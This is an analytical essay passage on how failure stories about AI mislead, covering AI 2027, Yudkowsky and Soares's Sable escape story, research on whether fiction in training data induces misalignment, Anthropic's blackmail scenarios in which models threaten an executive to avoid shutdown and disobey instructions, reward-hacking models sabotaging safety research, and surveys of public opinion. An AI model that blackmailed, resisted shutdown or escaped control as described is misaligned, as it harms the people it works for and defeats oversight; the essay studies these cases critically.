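Adding details to a failure story quickly lowers its probability. If a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance given that the previous ones have happened, the probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Now the storyteller adds that the company is in California, that the attack begins at night and that the first person to notice is a junior engineer. If each of these details has a 50% chance, the probability of the complete story is 0.33 × 0.5³, or about 0.04. The longer story is an eighth as likely, though it may be easier to picture and more gripping.

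A critic who judges the risk by the 4% figure would also be mistaken. The danger doesn't depend on what time of day the attack begins, so the relevant probability is still 33%. There may also be other routes to the same outcome. With three more independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the probability of at least one occurring would be about 51%.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can give too low a result if the steps are connected and the calculation ignores this. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances in the next three should rise. Likewise, an AI that has already deceived its developers twice may be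 better at deceiving them than anyone had assumed.

People commit the conjunction fallacy less often when they are asked for frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the error, and only 11% did if they first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

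### Detail as a test

The builder-breaker method also keeps adding detail to a story, but the detail serves to expose contradictions, as it did with the atom story, and not to make the failure seem likely.

Adding details helps test a failure story only if those details could turn out to be impossible. If the story says "The AI passed its safety tests because it recognised them", a critic can ask how it recognised them, but the colour of someone's earrings gives her nothing to question. Once the story has survived her questions, its teller should drop the particulars and estimate the probability of the general failure. The effort he put into the details shouldn't make him more confident, although experiments suggest that it tends to.

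### Explaining something makes it seem likelier

In the 1970s the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues gave people the case histories of real patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or running for office. The people knew, or learned afterwards, that the event was hypothetical, but they still thought it was more likely than other people did. John Carroll similarly found, before the 1976 American presidential election, that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did.

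The researchers chose which outcome each person explained, so the explanations can't have been reliable evidence about the outcomes. The effect may arise partly because people who have built one explanation find it harder to think of others. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman later found that the effect was smaller when people were also asked to explain a different outcome. Someone writing an AI failure story could also write an equally careful account of how the same system turns out to be harmless.

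Writing several stories can make each outcome seem more likely without making the alternatives seem less likely. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The experts found many of the scenarios believable and raised their probabilities so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The experts who were most open to different ideas, and who had generally been the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

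A planning team that reads five vivid accounts of AI disaster should check that its probabilities don't total more than 100%. If it gives each story a 30% chance and no two can both happen, the total is 150%, even before counting futures in which nothing goes badly wrong. Dividing each estimate by the total would bring the sum down to 100%, but would still leave no room for futures nobody wrote about. The team would do better to set aside some probability for those futures first.

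### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over more of its research. In late 2027 the company finds evidence that its best system is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on because it fears falling behind China, and in 2030 AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, it slows down and people stay in control, though a very small group holds most of the power.

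AI 2027 compares its scenario to the war games in which the American military plays out a conflict over Taiwan. Its authors say that describing the whole course of events made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions let other people judge later who was right. They also give a good example of a scenario that predicted well, though they chose it themselves. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario foresaw American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

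*AI 2027* avoids the usual plot in some ways. Its AI systems seem helpful until the end, and the worse ending has no long war and no rescue. In other ways it is a thriller, with a rival to beat, a handful of people in one company and the White House making the decisions, and an outcome that depends on one meeting. Alexander, a co-author, had volunteered to rewrite his colleagues' material in a more engaging style.

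The title of *AI 2027* illustrates Yudkowsky's point about distributions. Its authors have explained that 2027 was the year they considered most likely for the arrival of the most advanced AI, but that their median estimates were later. The most likely year may still have only, say, a 15% chance. A story has to put the event in a particular year, and many readers took the date for a confident prediction.

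The steps in AI 2027's story can't all come true, as critics object, but the authors don't claim that they will. Arguments about the forecasts behind the story are more useful. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model used to estimate when AI would be able to replace the best programmers. He found that one version relied on a curve that shot up to infinity within a few years, almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start, and he thought the authors had given little justification for it. They corrected several mistakes he had found but said that this didn't change their conclusions much. Nobody could have found the problem with the curve by reading the story, because a story can describe a breakthrough without showing the model used to predict it.

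Early in 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the other predictions were on track. For example, they had forecast that by mid-2025 AI agents would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The best published scores that summer were about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 30 months between the scenario's publication and the decision that splits the story would become about 46, moving the decision from late 2027 to early 2029.

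The authors graded their own predictions, and someone else might have been stricter about what counts as on track. The year they graded is also the least controversial part of the story. It can show whether AI was improving roughly as fast as they expected, but not whether it would deceive its developers or kill anyone. Early steps that come true still make the whole story more likely. In the earlier example with five steps at 80%, the chance that all five happen rises from 33% to 51% once the first two have happened. Steps that happen late or only partly justify a smaller increase, and the increase doesn't apply to details that weren't graded.

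### Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story about an AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic sets Sable to work on hard math problems, and it uses the time to plan its escape. It copies itself onto other computers, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. People need AI to find treatments, so they give it still more computers, and in the end everyone dies.

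Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that events won't happen the way their story describes. They claim to know the ending but not the path to it, much as someone playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing but can't predict its moves. They include the story because readers find it hard to take an ending seriously when they can't imagine any way of reaching it.

In his review of the book, Alexander, who shares many of their fears, complained that the story's plot depends on a new technique that suddenly makes Sable far more capable, and that it sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the technique is one of many possible routes. If so, whether Sable's route seems likely or unlikely should have little effect on a reader's confidence in their conclusion.

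The chess comparison has a similar limit. We know that the program will win because it has beaten strong players many thousands of times. No such record exists for a superintelligent AI against humanity, and people disagree about whether it would be that much stronger and whether it would want something that kills us. The rest of the book argues for both claims, and belief in them has to rest on those arguments rather than on the story, in which Sable wins because the writers chose that outcome.

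### The argument that wins in the story

A reader has accused Yudkowsky of using fictional evidence in a dialogue where two robot aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about what they will find on a distant planet. Trapaucius makes bad arguments for feeling safe, and Klurl offers examples of how he could be wrong. When they arrive, they find present-day Earth, which matches Klurl's examples remarkably well. In the preface, Yudkowsky says the piece is best considered nonfiction with a fictional frame. The reader called this a sleight of hand, because the story makes Klurl's guesses look like good predictions when he had often done nothing to justify them. He compared it to a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery, which is misleading about prayer even though prayer and lotteries are both real.

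Another reader defended the dialogue. Klurl says several times that he can't predict exactly what they will find, so the coincidence isn't meant to prove that he can. The coincidence lets Yudkowsky use a counterexample that his audience already knows. The defender also offered a different comparison, in which someone fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds. Most people would call that story fair, because woodworking classes usually help.

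The critic agreed that fairness depends on how likely the events are, but he didn't think the dialogue met that standard. A coincidence that always favours the same character will influence some readers, whatever that character says about his own uncertainty. More importantly, we can call the woodworking story fair and the lottery story unfair only because we already know how often classes and prayers work. Nobody knows that about superintelligent machines, so a reader can't tell whether a story about them is more like the woodworking story or the lottery story.

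## When models learn from stories about AI

Stories about AI, unlike stories about asteroids, can affect their subject. A novel about a hostile AI may end up in the text that a company uses to train a model, and the model may then learn to behave like the machine in the novel. People overlook this possibility when they dismiss a failure story because it sounds like fiction, or when they see an AI act like a film villain and conclude that the screenwriter understood AI.

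### From a story to a model's behaviour

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers call this stage pretraining. In later stages, known together as post-training, they teach the model to act as a helpful assistant. Fiction could influence its conduct in four steps:

1. The documents include many stories, reviews and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off.
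2. Because the model has to predict such text, it learns to expect this conduct from anything described as an AI.
3. A developer tells the model that it is an AI and gives it a task that resembles the plot of those stories, perhaps because someone plans to shut it down.
4. The model continues the text as the stories usually continue. If it can send email, the continuation may be a threat that lands in someone's inbox.

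Post-training should replace these expectations with better ones, so the danger is greatest in situations that post-training didn't cover.

*Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, an online essay, suggests that a model could learn a pattern from fiction and misapply it even in a situation it treats as real. Something similar happened to the people who picked up false facts from short stories and later believed they had known them all along.

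*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (March 2025), by Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind, argues that training a model to predict a blog post about how powerful AI will have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner wanted AI companies to test this and, if it proved true, to change how they train models. Some readers doubted that removing such text would help for long, since a capable AI would work out for itself that deception can be useful. Turner replied that a model can learn about deception without becoming inclined to deceive, but that text saying AIs deceive might make it do so.

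Another reader complained that Turner cited a passage about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an influence on one model, but left out the next most influential passage. The reader took that passage as a sign that the model understood self-preservation even without fictional examples. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner says the effect is still "pretty hypothetical".

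Turner doesn't want people to stop writing about dangerous AI. He added a note to his essay asking for changes to AI training, not to human conversations, and he doubts that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of other words. One of his readers added that if writing about dangerous AI can corrupt a model, developers need to know, and they won't find out unless people discuss it. Some readers of *AI 2027* did say that people should stop, and AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to them.

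### Changing the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training small language models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed hostile non-human minds such as HAL, about 9% of the total. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

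The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers a harmless option and a harmful one, such as a way for an AI to gain power or avoid a shutdown. One question comes from a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI designs its successor. The model can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether the models would apply what they had learned to new situations. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the harmful option.

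| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI from the training data lowered the rate of harmful choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. This is good evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes a model more likely to choose the harmful option. Ignorance alone can't explain the drop, because a model that guessed would choose the harmful option half the time. But the filter removed news reports and research papers as well as novels, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from fiction.

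Adding bad examples raised the rate of harmful choices by only six percentage points on the situations the documents covered, to about chance, and not at all on the others. After post-training, this model chose the harmful option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to train out later. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, they found increases that survived post-training.

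Good examples had a much larger effect, which lasted through post-training. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The researchers also tried to teach good conduct through fiction, including old novels rewritten to add a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These and other stories worked much less well than plain descriptions of what an AI did and why. This may be because much of a story's text is plot and scenery, or because the stories involved less serious choices than the test questions. Fazio and colleagues' human readers likewise learned more errors from lists than from stories. Stories about bad AI may have a similarly weak effect on a model.

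Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones. Their questionnaire also measured which options the models chose rather than how they acted, and the models weren't capable enough to work as agents.

### The blackmail scenarios

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) looked at what more capable models do when they can act. According to LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, the researchers put 16 leading models into simulated companies as email agents and gave each a harmless goal. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) retells a scenario in which the model works for a fictional company called Summit Bridge, and an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the model down. The model learns from company email that Johnson is having an affair, and it can threaten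 to expose him.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, which seem to be for the worst models, not all 16. Models often disobeyed direct commands not to do harm. They also blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning than when they called it a test.

The models may still have been only playing a part, although that difference seems to count against it. The researchers didn't decide which runs a model would treat as real, and the model may have written those words as part of the role, just as a character in a thriller rarely remarks that he might be in one. A model that has noticed a test may also behave well because of the test, and if so, we can learn little from the lower rate about what it would do unobserved.

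A better test would make a model believe one thing or the other and compare the results. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which had extra training meant to make it believe statements in a marked part of the prompt. Telling the model that the situation was real did not clearly change how often it blackmailed. Giving it the goal of putting results above ethics did, at least when the goal was in its main instructions. It then blackmailed in 23 of 60 runs, compared with 11 of 60 with no goal. The plot was the same in both cases, so the plot alone doesn't determine what a model does, though the model sometimes blackmailed even without being given a goal to protect.

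### Anthropic's explanation

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues say they think the main cause was a gap in post-training. Nearly all the examples of safe behaviour used to train Claude 4 were conversations without tools. When the model had to work as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining and treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story".

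They have some evidence for this from a related scenario, in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The incentives were the same, so the name must have mattered, presumably because post-training taught the model how Claude behaves but not how other AIs do.

The researchers also trained models on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. These models misbehaved less in the test scenarios, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A larger set, which included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Stories worked better here than they had for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because the models were more capable or because these stories illustrated those principles.

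An earlier Anthropic experiment makes it more plausible that such associations matter. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks with loopholes, and the models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. According to Hryszko, changing one line in the prompt's description of the cheating reduced this spread by 75–90%. The models could still cheat, so the spread must have depended partly on what they associated with cheating.

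None of this shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and they didn't test this by training a model without it. A remedy can also work without removing the cause. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations in which an AI advises people about ethical dilemmas, and misbehaviour fell almost to zero even though these weren't stories about AI.

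Public accounts left out much of the caution. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as mainly blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description covers Yudkowsky's warnings as well as *The Terminator*. Leistner's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, mentions only the stories. Blaming stories is convenient for a company whose product misbehaved, though Kutasov and colleagues also blame Anthropic's own training.

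### Playing a part

Some critics think the blackmail rates mostly reflect how the researchers wrote the scene. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme against people with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and realised that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think researchers who write elaborate scenarios may be prompting models in a similar way. The blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The critics also compare the model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being any more likely to hurt someone after the show.

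Anthropic's researchers noticed the problem themselves. They admit in their conclusion, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, that putting so many important facts next to each other may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect. Chekhov advised playwrights not to put a loaded gun on stage unless someone was going to fire it. An email about the executive's affair similarly creates the expectation that someone will use it.

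Later work supports part of this criticism. Hryszko describes a 2025 study in which Gomez gave ten models a way to raise concerns with someone independent, and the blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. We can therefore learn little from the original rates about an ordinary office, where an employee with a grievance can usually complain to someone. But Gomez also found that two models sometimes used sensitive information as leverage when nothing threatened them or their goals.

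The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, answers that the point of the study was to find situations in which models behave terribly. He considers it worse for a model to misbehave in a scenario it can tell is unrealistic than in a realistic one.

The comparison with an actor also fails once a model has tools. An actor's gun fires blanks, but an email agent that threatens someone as part of a role has sent a real email. Some of the models that broke into real companies in 2026 had reasoned that their targets were part of an exercise. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model able to do harm is a risk whatever its inclinations, but they consider it a smaller risk because people can tell an obedient model what to do. In the blackmail study, telling models not to endanger people made them misbehave less often but didn't stop them.

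So the harm is just as real if the model is playing a role, but it may be rarer. A model that blackmails people only in scenes written like thrillers will seldom encounter such a scene in ordinary use, unless somebody writes one to provoke the blackmail.

### Changing only the drama

To find out how much the drama affects a model's behavior, researchers could keep the model's goal, tools, information and options the same and change only what makes the scenario read like a plot. In one version, anguished emails would reveal the affair while colleagues counted down the hours to the shutdown. In the other, flat administrative prose would present the same facts in the same order and at the same length. The researchers should also question the model about both versions to check that it understands its situation equally well in each.

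Summerfield and colleagues suggest a related test with the same conflict between instructions in a harmless setting. For example, researchers might tell a model to recommend dessert A but also give it information that dessert B is better. If the model wavers as much over dessert as over a shutdown, its wavering over the shutdown isn't evidence that it wants to survive.

Repeating the blackmail test with a model trained without stories about AI would help to separate three explanations:

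| Explanation | Effect of plain wording | Effect of training without AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| The model pursues its goal by whatever means work | None | None |
| The model plays along with anything that reads like a plot | Less blackmail | Less blackmail, if AI stories supplied the plot |
| The model learned from fiction how AIs behave and applies it everywhere | None | Less blackmail |

Researchers could test the effect of wording with relatively few runs. If a model resorted to blackmail in 40% of runs with dramatic wording and 20% with plain wording, about 80 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training a capable model without AI stories would take far more computing, since even Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours each on a high-end chip.

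The closest existing experiments have produced mixed results. Hryszko made the prompt's description of the relationship between the AI and the people it worked with friendlier, but left the AI's goals, instructions and constraints alone. The share of runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, produced threats and other coercive messages fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The other three models misbehaved too rarely to show a difference. However, a friendlier description may also suggest to a model that it has less to fear, so the drop may not be due only to the story being less dramatic.

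*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes models playing a game about contributing to a shared fund, with the same rules written in either technical or narrative wording. One model gave on average 18.71 of its 20 tokens under the technical wording and 18.79 under the narrative. Another gave somewhat more under the narrative but still kept most of its tokens. The researchers ran the narrative version only once, and a story about sharing money isn't much like a story about a rogue AI.

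### Which systems fiction can influence

Resemblance to fiction should make a failure story more believable only if fiction could have influenced the system in the story. This is plausible for a language model that learned from a lot of text about AI, is told in its prompt that it is an AI, and faces a situation that is common in fiction but was rare in its post-training. Claude 4 was in this position in the blackmail scenario. For such a model, the resemblance can have a likelihood ratio above 1, though probably not far above it, because Tice and colleagues' bad examples had little effect.

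The same reasoning doesn't apply to a program that learned chess by playing against itself, or to the system in Christiano's camera story, which would fake its videos even if nobody had ever written a novel about AI.

Fiction makes only some parts of a failure story more likely, even for a language model that has learned from it. It may make the model more likely to lie or to resist being shut down, but it doesn't determine whether the model succeeds. A reader might therefore think it more likely that an email agent will threaten someone, but no more likely that it will escape or take over the company.

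Developers can also weaken the influence of fiction. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has substantially improved its models' behaviour since Claude Opus 4.5, partly with methods like the ones they describe. Developers are also more likely to test for failures they have heard of, including those that films have made well known. In a new model, those failures may now be less likely than ones nobody has thought to test for.

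Researchers disagree about whether fiction will matter more or less as AI improves. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, thinks the problem may become far worse when models begin to see themselves as superhuman AIs, because the text they learned from seems to portray such AIs much more negatively. One of Turner's readers expects fiction to matter mainly for the first systems that are barely superhuman. He thinks an AI would discover the strategies found in fiction on its own after many rounds of improving itself. If he is right, the most capable systems will do what works, whether or not it appeared in fiction.

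## Detecting the two errors in public opinion

Tice and colleagues could train one language model on text about AI and another without it, then compare the two. Researchers who study public opinion can't do this with people, who have been watching films since childhood. Instead, they have to ask people for their reasons, change the wording of a question, compare film fans with everyone else, or show people something new and see whether their answers change.

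Absurdity bias and fictional evidence are errors about how likely something is, so a survey question about worry or action can detect them only indirectly. Someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe without worrying about it, or worry without being willing to do anything. In February 2023, 55% of Americans told the pollster Monmouth that they were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A reader of *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, took this to mean that 55% considered AI an existential threat. Rethink Priorities replied that worry is different from belief. When it had asked people for the probability of extinction from AI, the median answer was 15%, and 13% of people said zero.

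### Asking people for their reasons

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why, then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes. One explanation could count towards several themes.

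| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people mentioned science fiction. One of them wrote that those who worry "watch a little too many sci fi movies". One reader of the results said that AI risk campaigners often worry about sounding like science fiction. The survey suggests that they will seldom hear the public state this objection explicitly.

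But people can find a claim absurd without mentioning films. One respondent called extinction "really far-fetched" and another dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales". Rethink Priorities quotes both as examples of people who expect humans to control AI. A third said that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably, so the danger didn't feel close. She was judging future machines by the ones she was used to, which is the absurdity heuristic, but her answer was counted under "not yet".

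The statement's wording also made some answers more likely. It mentions nuclear war, so many people replied that nuclear war was worse, though they might still have supported measures to make AI safer.

People may not know their own reasons, either. The people who read about Dick in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment would probably not have said that his description made them ignore the number of engineers. The researchers found this effect only by comparing two groups. Similarly, someone might feel that a story about AI is silly, look for a better reason to reject it, and sincerely report that climate change is more urgent. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the reasons it collected may be rationalisations, and that people who gave up one reason might still disagree for another.

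The survey could not detect wrongful acceptance, because Rethink Priorities did not sort the explanations of people who agreed with the statement. Many of these people just repeated that AI was risky. Asking them about films might not have helped much, since people who learn something from a story often think they already knew it.

### What comes to mind

Researchers can also see how readily people think of films without being prompted. In March 2020, a University of Delaware team asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 11% named something from science fiction. The most common example was *The Terminator* or its computer network Skynet, with 35 mentions.

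If easily recalled films turned people against AI, those who named one should have supported AI less. After allowing for education, gender and other differences, Brewer and colleagues found a gap of only 0.03 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.06. This is good evidence against a large difference in support, but the survey didn't ask how likely people thought a disaster was. Some people also thought of friendly machines, such as Data from *Star Trek*.

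Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, separated what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 Budapest students in non-technical subjects, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students first described the best and worst futures they could imagine, however unlikely, and in another part of the interview said what they thought would happen. They described bad futures easily, often with the help of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but had trouble describing good ones in any detail.

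Most of the students didn't expect the films to come true. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic and six considered it entirely unrealistic, while most of the rest thought it exaggerated something real. They tended to put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more optimistic about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real dangers because they resemble science fiction, but interviews can't show how often this happens.

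Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight students said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up. Depending on how researchers ask, 3%, 11% or 83% of people mention science fiction. None of these figures measures how many people's judgement it has distorted, because mentioning a film doesn't prove that it changed someone's beliefs.

### Changing the label

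Campaigners who want to ban weapons that choose their own targets call them "killer robots", and critics have accused the campaigners of scare tactics. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether the words frighten people, and described the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. She surveyed 1,000 Americans, half of whom read about "lethal robots" and "killer robots" while the other half read plainer military terms. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and the difference between the groups was within the margin of error. With 500 people in each group, she could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points.

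A reader of the blog had the opposite worry, that "killer robots" sounds like a comic book and makes a serious issue easy to belittle. Both effects could occur at once. If the label made 15% of people more opposed and another 15% less opposed by the same amount, the average would stay the same even though 30% of people had changed their answers. Because an average can hide both errors this kind of experiment is meant to find, researchers should also check whether the label pushes answers towards the two ends of the scale.

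Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the influence of films, as they describe on the politics website Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Neither the term "killer robots" nor answering the film questions first made a significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just answered the film questions.

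Young and Carpenter varied the order of the questions, so this last result suggests that reminding fans of the films changed their answers. Yudkowsky's availability explanation would predict this, since fans have more examples to remember. But the effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers. If they made up a tenth of the sample, each half would have had only about 50 of them, few enough for chance to produce a large difference. People can also oppose a weapon without believing that it will turn on its makers. When people explained their opposition in their own words, they mostly gave moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

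In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) had people read a text presenting AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. The texts came with pictures of voice assistants, friendly robots or menacing film machines, or with no picture. People who read the progress text were more supportive of AI, but the pictures made no difference on their own. According to Brewer and colleagues, support was lowest among people who saw the menacing machines with the Pandora's box text. A frightening picture may therefore reinforce a frightening argument even if it isn't persuasive by itself. But the two texts made different claims about AI, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of drama alone.

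### Comparing fans with everyone else

The Delaware survey's results are compatible with Young and Carpenter's, though the two seem to conflict. *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views*, an article on the university's news site, UDaily, reports that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch any. This is consistent with Young and Carpenter because someone can like AI in general and still not want it to decide whom to kill.

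Neither comparison shows how science fiction affects its viewers' opinions. People who already love technology may watch more science fiction, or something else could cause both the viewing and the opinion. Men in the Delaware survey were more supportive of AI than women, so if men also watched more science fiction, fans would look more supportive even if the films had no effect. When Brewer and colleagues controlled for gender, education, interest in technology news and several other differences, viewing no longer clearly predicted support.

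Such adjustments can also remove part of a real effect. If science fiction leads people to follow technology news, and the news makes them like AI, then comparing only people who follow the news equally closely hides part of science fiction's influence.

Following the same people over time helps somewhat. The researchers questioned 1,205 of the original participants again about six months later. Viewing science fiction predicted almost no change in support, 0.02 points for each step up in how often people watched, with a standard error of 0.03. But long-time fans may have formed their opinions well before the first interview. Viewing predicted a more favourable change among people who followed technology news closely than among those who didn't, and a less favourable change among people who often talked about technology than among those who didn't. These patterns and a third, involving news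 and conversation, together explained less than 1% of the variation in later attitudes.

It is also hard to find people with no exposure to science fiction. One of Vicsek and Pinter's students said that *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it. If people pick up the plot from jokes and conversation, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate its influence. Asking how often someone watches science fiction also doesn't distinguish stories about friendly AI, such as Data, from stories about hostile AI, such as Skynet.

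### Showing people a film

An experimenter can avoid these problems by deciding who watches what. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, journalists interview a man building a time machine. Both groups therefore watched science fiction, but only one saw a robot.

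The students who had seen the robot felt they had a much clearer idea of what robots could do for the elderly, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points immediately after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, with standard errors of about 0.25, so the film could have increased willingness moderately or reduced it by a smaller amount.

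Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their values, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. The researchers controlled which film the students watched, but not how clear their ideas were or how well the robots suited them. Those links are correlations and may exist because some students liked robots to begin with.

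The result about clarity matters more for failure stories. One film gave students a definite and lasting picture of a machine that few of them can have met. A film about a robot uprising might likewise give people a clear idea of how AI goes wrong without making them think it likely. Researchers would need to ask about both, and Appel and colleagues asked about neither. They also note that a film in which the technology is dangerous might have had a different effect.

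### Headlines about extinction

Most people hear about AI risk from the news. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers then asked what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious each would be.

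Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the difference was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Every group in the third experiment still considered present harms such as bias and misinformation more likely than existential ones.

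Hoes and Gilardi describe these results in terms of "concern", but the questions were about belief. After the first experiment, they also realised that its question about capability might mix up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Someone who reads about a new danger may reasonably decide that AI could cause a catastrophe and still think it probably won't.

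They mainly wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, accepts this as evidence about individuals but adds that governments and funders might still neglect present harms, which a survey of the public can't rule out.

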